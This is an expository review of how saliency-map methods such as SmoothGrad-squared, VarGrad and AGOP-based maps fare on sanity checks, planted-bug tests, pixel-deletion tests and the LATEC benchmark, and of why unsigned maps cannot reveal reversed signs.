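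### Squared gradients averaged over a dataset

A recent study tests the same statistic as SmoothGrad-squared, but averaged over different inputs. For an input with gradient vector $g$, the gradient outer product is the matrix $gg^{\mathsf T}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $g_i g_j$. Averaging this matrix over many inputs gives the average gradient outer product, or AGOP, which theorists use to study which features a network learns. Its diagonal contains the mean of $g_i^2$ for each input feature $i$.

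If the inputs are noisy copies of one image, this diagonal is exactly the SmoothGrad-squared map. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, averages over the training set instead:

$$M_{ii} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial f\big(x^{(s)}\big)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

where $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$ are the training images and $f$ is the logit of the class predicted for each one. The result is a single map for the whole dataset. A high value means that the network is sensitive to that pixel position across many images, which may not be true of the image someone wants explained. Katakam calls this map AGOP-Global. A second map, AGOP-Weighted, multiplies the absolute gradient for the current image by the square root of $M_{ii}$, after scaling the largest $M_{ii}$ to 1.

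The main experiment used 8-by-8-pixel images in which a four-pixel shape determines the class. The score below is the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the shape, divided by their combined area. SmoothGrad used 50 copies and a noise level of 0.15.

| Map | Shape added to background | Shape multiplied with background | Shape in a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
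| Plain gradient | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 |
| AGOP-Global | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 |
| AGOP-Weighted | 0.314 | 0.204 | 0.233 |

AGOP-Global, which averages over the dataset, beat SmoothGrad when the shape stayed in the same place, but fell almost to the random level when the shape moved. SmoothGrad-squared doesn't have this weakness, because it averages over noisy copies of a single image. AGOP-Global's results are therefore weak evidence of how well SmoothGrad-squared would do, and Katakam tested neither SmoothGrad-squared nor VarGrad.

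In a fourth task, which is more relevant to squaring, the class depended on an exclusive-or of pixel values, so a pixel could raise the score in one image and lower it in another. Katakam predicted that every method based on first derivatives would fail here because the gradients average to about zero, but squared gradients don't cancel. The highest-valued pixel of AGOP-Global lay on the shape in 50% of images, compared with 33% for SmoothGrad, 21% for the plain gradient and 5% for a random map. The overlap scores for this task are unusable because several are negative, which is impossible for an overlap.

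Katakam also reports that the findings carry over to a ResNet-18 classifier trained on a new task, deciding whether metal or rubber objects dominate in CLEVR-XAI scenes. The evidence is weak. AGOP-Weighted scored 0.129 for overlap, 18% more than Integrated Gradients, but a random map scored 0.130. SmoothGrad had the best overlap, 0.179, but its highest-scoring pixel lay on an object less often than a random pixel did.

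The full matrix contains some information about direction that its diagonal lacks. If two features have gradients of 3 and −3, the entry for the pair is −9, while two gradients of 3 give +9. The sign shows whether the features push the score in the same direction, but not which direction, because replacing $f$ with $-f$ leaves every entry unchanged. For a full-sized photograph, the matrix would be as large as the Hessian, so Katakam keeps only the diagonal.

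### Networks with random weights

A map that explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and comparing the maps before and after. It used Inception-v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). A second test compared the maps of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with those of a network trained on the true labels.

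Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, and so did SmoothGrad in the label test. Guided Backprop hardly changed when the weights were randomised. VarGrad appears in the plots, but the paper contains no separate conclusion about it and no mention of SmoothGrad-squared.

The results for Integrated Gradients help to interpret unsigned maps. Randomising just the top layers reduced the rank correlation between the original and new maps to about zero. The correlation between their absolute values stayed well above zero, and a person could still make out the bird in the picture. Randomising the weights had scrambled the signs but left much of the pattern of magnitudes in place.

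An unsigned map shows only the pattern of sizes. If randomising a network left the size of every gradient unchanged but gave each one a random sign, the plain gradient map would have a correlation of about zero with the original and appear to pass the test clearly. A map of squared gradients would be identical to the original and fail completely. One should therefore compare unsigned maps only with the absolute values of signed maps.

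Adebayo and colleagues had run an earlier version of the weight test, on 200 images per dataset, in the workshop paper that introduced VarGrad. Their conclusion there was more pessimistic. They reported that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones, and suggested that the network's architecture determines much of a map. In the longer paper, they replaced this with a separate conclusion for each method.

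#### Why architecture alone can produce a pattern

*Sanity Checks* analyses a network that applies one layer of small filters followed by ReLU units, then sums their outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The set of active units changes at edges, so gradient maps of this network look like the output of an edge detector, even with random filters.

The unsigned maps can behave quite differently on such a network. Take a single row of pixels and the score

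$$f(x) = \sum_j \max(0,\; x_{j+1} - x_{j-1}),$$

which adds up the increases in brightness from left to right. The gradient for pixel $i$ is 1 if $x_i > x_{i-2}$ and zero otherwise, minus 1 if $x_{i+2} > x_i$.

In a flat area, these comparisons depend only on the noise. Pixel $i$ is the brightest of the three pixels in a third of the noisy copies, where its gradient is 1, and the darkest in another third, where its gradient is −1. In the rest, its gradient is zero. The first pixel on the bright side of a sharp edge, where the step in brightness is much larger than the noise, is always brighter than the pixel two places to its left, so its gradient is 1 or 0 with equal probability.

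| Position | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat area | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Bright side of an edge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

SmoothGrad highlights the edge. The two unsigned maps, SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, give higher values to the flat area than to the edge, and the difference is larger for VarGrad. The noise repeatedly switches units on and off in the flat area, where the image has no contrast.

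Deep networks are more complicated, but something similar may have happened in CLEVR-XAI, whose scenes have a plain grey background. When Arras and colleagues counted pixels on any object as correct, VarGrad's rank accuracy was 0.29, compared with 0.36 for the plain gradient, so more of VarGrad's top-ranked pixels fell on the uninformative background.

#### Does the test depend on the images?

A map can stay the same after weight randomisation because the image contains only one thing to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight-randomisation test with tasks built from several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed, although Guided Backprop had failed the original test. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on the task and the data.

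Arras and colleagues make a related objection to the randomisation tests, arguing that randomised networks are too far removed from the prediction someone wants to explain. In their experiments, Guided Backprop located target objects better than plain gradients did, with a rank accuracy of 0.53 against 0.34, which is the opposite of the order one would expect from *Sanity Checks*. The two results are compatible, since the weight test can reveal that a map ignores part of the network, but passing it doesn't show that the map highlights the right pixels.

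### Planted bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues created networks with known faults and tested whether attribution maps would reveal them. The paper's printed definition of SmoothGrad-squared squares the gradients after averaging them, whereas the usual method squares them first, so the paper's results may not apply to the usual method.

To create one fault, they trained a classifier on pictures in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The classifier then reached 97% accuracy on backgrounds alone, so it had learned to use the background. They compared each method's maps for this classifier with two reference masks. One mask marked the whole background evenly, and the other weighted the background by the same method's map for a picture of the background alone. They made the comparison with the structural similarity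 index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical.

| Reference mask | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even background | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Weighted background | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The paper concludes that the methods it tested reveal the background fault. It bases this mainly on the second row and says that the even mask gave similar evidence. However, the even mask did not give similar evidence for the two unsigned methods, which scored 0.063 and 0.075, far below the other 13 methods' range of 0.44 to 0.70.

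The likely reason is that squaring makes most of a map very dark. After scaling to a maximum of 1, a few pixels are bright and the rest are close to zero, so the map looks nothing like an evenly bright background. The weighted mask comes from the same method, so it is equally dark, and SSIM is high for any two dark pictures. This is because the small constants that prevent division by zero in the SSIM formula dominate where both pictures are nearly black. With the usual constants, two patches with average values of 0.001 and 0.002, equally small standard deviations and unrelated patterns have an SSIM of about 0.98. VarGrad's 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that it found the background. Adebayo and colleagues checked that random noise gives an SSIM near zero, but their noise was not dark.

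Another experiment applied different networks to the same Fashion-MNIST pictures. Only one network had learned to classify clothing, so a useful map should look different for the others. The table shows the rank correlation between the clothing network's maps and the maps from each of the other networks.

| Other network trained on | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
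| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet | −0.002 | −0.010 | −0.010 | 0.028 |

Adebayo and colleagues summarise these results as essentially no correlation in how the networks rank features. This holds for the signed SmoothGrad map, but the unsigned maps had correlations between 0.25 and 0.43 for two of the three networks. An unsigned map would therefore have made it harder to notice that the wrong network was running.

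Random signs could explain why SmoothGrad's correlations were so low. They are a less certain explanation for the plain gradient's low correlations, because the paper defines the plain gradient with absolute values. If the rankings used that definition, the sizes of single gradients were unrelated across networks, and averaging over noisy copies brought out a pattern the networks shared.

No method was much help with mislabelled training images. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the images the wrong label, then compared maps of the same image from a network that had learned the correct label and one that had learned the incorrect label. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method.

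They also asked 54 people to judge whether dog classifiers were ready for sale, using maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. The participants relied mostly on the predicted breeds and rarely rejected a classifier because of its map. The study did not include the unsigned methods.

### Removing pixels without retraining

Deletion tests do not retrain the network, so removing pixels can lower its accuracy simply because the altered images look unlike its training data. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, estimated the size of this effect. They blurred pixels in ImageNet photographs, starting with the most important pixels, and recorded how the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell. The area above the accuracy curve is their fidelity score $F$. Blurring the least important pixels first gives a second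 area, $U$.

Some of $F$ comes from lost information and the rest from the strange look of the blurred images. To limit the second part, they repeated the test with masks taken from other, randomly chosen photographs and shifted sideways and up or down. Such masks say nothing about which pixels matter in the current photograph, so any difference between the two removal orders should come from the shape of the masks. Writing $F^s$ and $U^s$ for the areas with these borrowed masks, the part of $F$ due to artefacts is at most about

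$$\delta = U + \max(F^s - U^s,\, 0).$$

The argument assumes that a mask causes equally strong artefacts, on average, when applied to another photograph. Brocki and Chung took $U$ and $U^s$ from SmoothGrad-squared for every method, because it had the smallest $U$ and so gave the tightest limit. The results after blurring up to 40% of the pixels were:

| Ranking | Fidelity × 100 | Possible artefacts × 100 |
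|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Plain gradient | 12.6 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.8 | 1.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 16.8 | 1.0 |

Subtracting the possible artefacts leaves a range of 16.3 to 17.3 for SmoothGrad and 15.8 to 16.8 for SmoothGrad-squared. The ranges overlap, and both lie well above the plain gradient's. When the test blurred only 20% of the pixels, SmoothGrad came first.

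This differs sharply from ROAR, in which SmoothGrad did worse than random removal and SmoothGrad-squared did extremely well. Both experiments used a ResNet-50, ImageNet and 15 noisy copies. But Brocki and Chung summed the absolute values of the colour channels for every method, so strongly negative pixels ranked as high as strongly positive ones. They also used blur and didn't retrain, so the treatment of signs may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits the argument by Cai and colleagues that leaving negative pixels in the image made SmoothGrad look so poor.

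#### Training the network to expect missing pixels

The same researchers, Brocki and Chung, later tried to prevent the artefacts by changing how the network was trained. In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023), they set random pixels and small squares to zero in about half of the training batches, so that the network would already have seen images with missing pixels. They used this network both to compute the maps and to test them. On Food101, the training lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 81.5%.

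Their score is the area between two curves that track the predicted class's logit as pixels are removed, one starting with the least important pixels and the other with the most important. A larger area is better. The 95% confidence intervals for these Food101 results extend at most 1 point either way.

| Map | Ordinary training | Training with missing pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, absolute | 15.5 | 24.8 |
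| SmoothGrad, absolute | 22.2 | 28.9 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| SmoothGrad times input, absolute | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |

SmoothGrad-squared was the best unsigned map on all three datasets tested, with either kind of training. This is the clearest evidence outside ROAR that squaring before averaging can improve on the absolute value of SmoothGrad. However, the method's lead on Food101 fell from 9 points to 2.4 when the network was trained on images with missing pixels, so much of the original lead may have come from artefacts.

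The signed maps improved far more. Multiplying by the input cannot explain this alone, because SmoothGrad times input scored only 27.0 with absolute values and 69.4 with the sign kept.

A small example shows why the sign matters here. For $f(x) = 3x_1 - 3x_2$ with both features equal to 1, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 3. The gradient times the input gives 3 and −3, which predicts both changes correctly. SmoothGrad-squared gives 9 to both features, so it cannot rank them. In the experiment, removing the pixels with negative values first raised the logit, as the signed maps predicted. This rise disappeared with ordinary training, probably because the images' strange appearance lowered the logit at the same time.

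This test puts unsigned maps at a disadvantage. Removing the pixels an unsigned map ranks as unimportant can at best leave the logit unchanged, whereas following a signed map can raise it, because the evidence against the class is removed first. The large gap therefore shows that signs help to predict whether the logit will rise or fall, but not that signed maps are better for finding the region a network uses. Brocki and Chung didn't test VarGrad in either study.

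### Concentrated maps and the LATEC benchmark

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built LATEC, the largest comparison of this kind, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. Each metric measures faithfulness (whether the map matches the network's behaviour), robustness (whether it stays stable under small changes) or complexity (whether it is concise enough to understand).

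Klein and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad and VarGrad versions of the methods. Unlike Hooker and colleagues, they found that neither substantially improved faithfulness or robustness. The only notable effect was that SmoothGrad produced more localised maps, which reduced complexity. They therefore left the noise-based versions out of the main benchmark.

It is a little surprising that robustness did not improve, since more noise provably limits how abruptly a SmoothGrad map can change. But the proofs concern the worst case at a given noise level, and the unsmoothed maps may already have been stable enough on typical images for the limit to make little difference.

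Lower complexity is not evidence that a map is more accurate. A standard complexity measure divides each pixel's value by the map's total and computes the entropy of the resulting shares, which is low if a few pixels hold most of the total. A map with values 3 and 2 has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Squaring the values lowers this to 0.89 bits, although the ranking is the same and a deletion test would give the same result. A map that puts all its value on one randomly chosen pixel has an entropy of zero, the best possible score, even though the choice of pixel has nothing to do with the model.

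Klein and colleagues noticed a related problem with their complexity metrics. Because the metrics treat every pixel separately, methods that produce smooth, well-localised patches scored as more complex than methods that produce a few isolated dots, even though a person would probably find the patches easier to read.

They also warn against trusting any single metric. For some attribution methods, the metrics within a group agreed on a ranking significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. A noise-based method could therefore look good or bad depending on which metric a study used. The deletion scores that favoured squaring in the work of Mehrpanah and colleagues are only one of many possible metrics.

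### Could these tests detect a wrong direction?

A bug that reversed the sign of every gradient would make features that raise the score appear to lower it in a signed map. It would leave SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad maps unchanged, so no test of those maps could detect it. Most of these tests would also miss it in a signed map.

| Test | Would it detect reversed signs in a signed map? |
|---|---|
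| CLEVR-XAI, with the scoring used for these methods | No, because it removes the signs before scoring |
| Katakam's shape and scene tests | No, because all the maps are non-negative |
| Random weights or labels | No, because both maps would be reversed and their correlation would stay the same |
| Planted background | No, because the masks mark a location and not a direction |
| Blurred pixels (2022) | No, because it uses absolute values |
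| Training with missing pixels (2023) | Yes, because the two removal orders would swap and the score would become negative |
| LATEC | Some faithfulness metrics could, if the maps keep their signs, but complexity metrics could not |

*Sanity Checks* reports correlations without absolute values, but these measure only whether the signs of the attributions changed when the weights did, not whether the signs were correct. A method that got every sign wrong in both the trained and the randomised network would pass the random-weight test.

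Even the 2023 test checks direction in only one sense. It sets pixels to zero, so it measures whether a pixel's present value raises or lowers the logit relative to black, or whatever colour zero represents. A plain SmoothGrad value can correctly predict the effect of brightening a pixel and still have the wrong sign for this test, because a gradient and a contribution can have opposite signs. Testing the sign of SmoothGrad itself would require brightening or darkening pixels slightly and checking whether the score changes as predicted.
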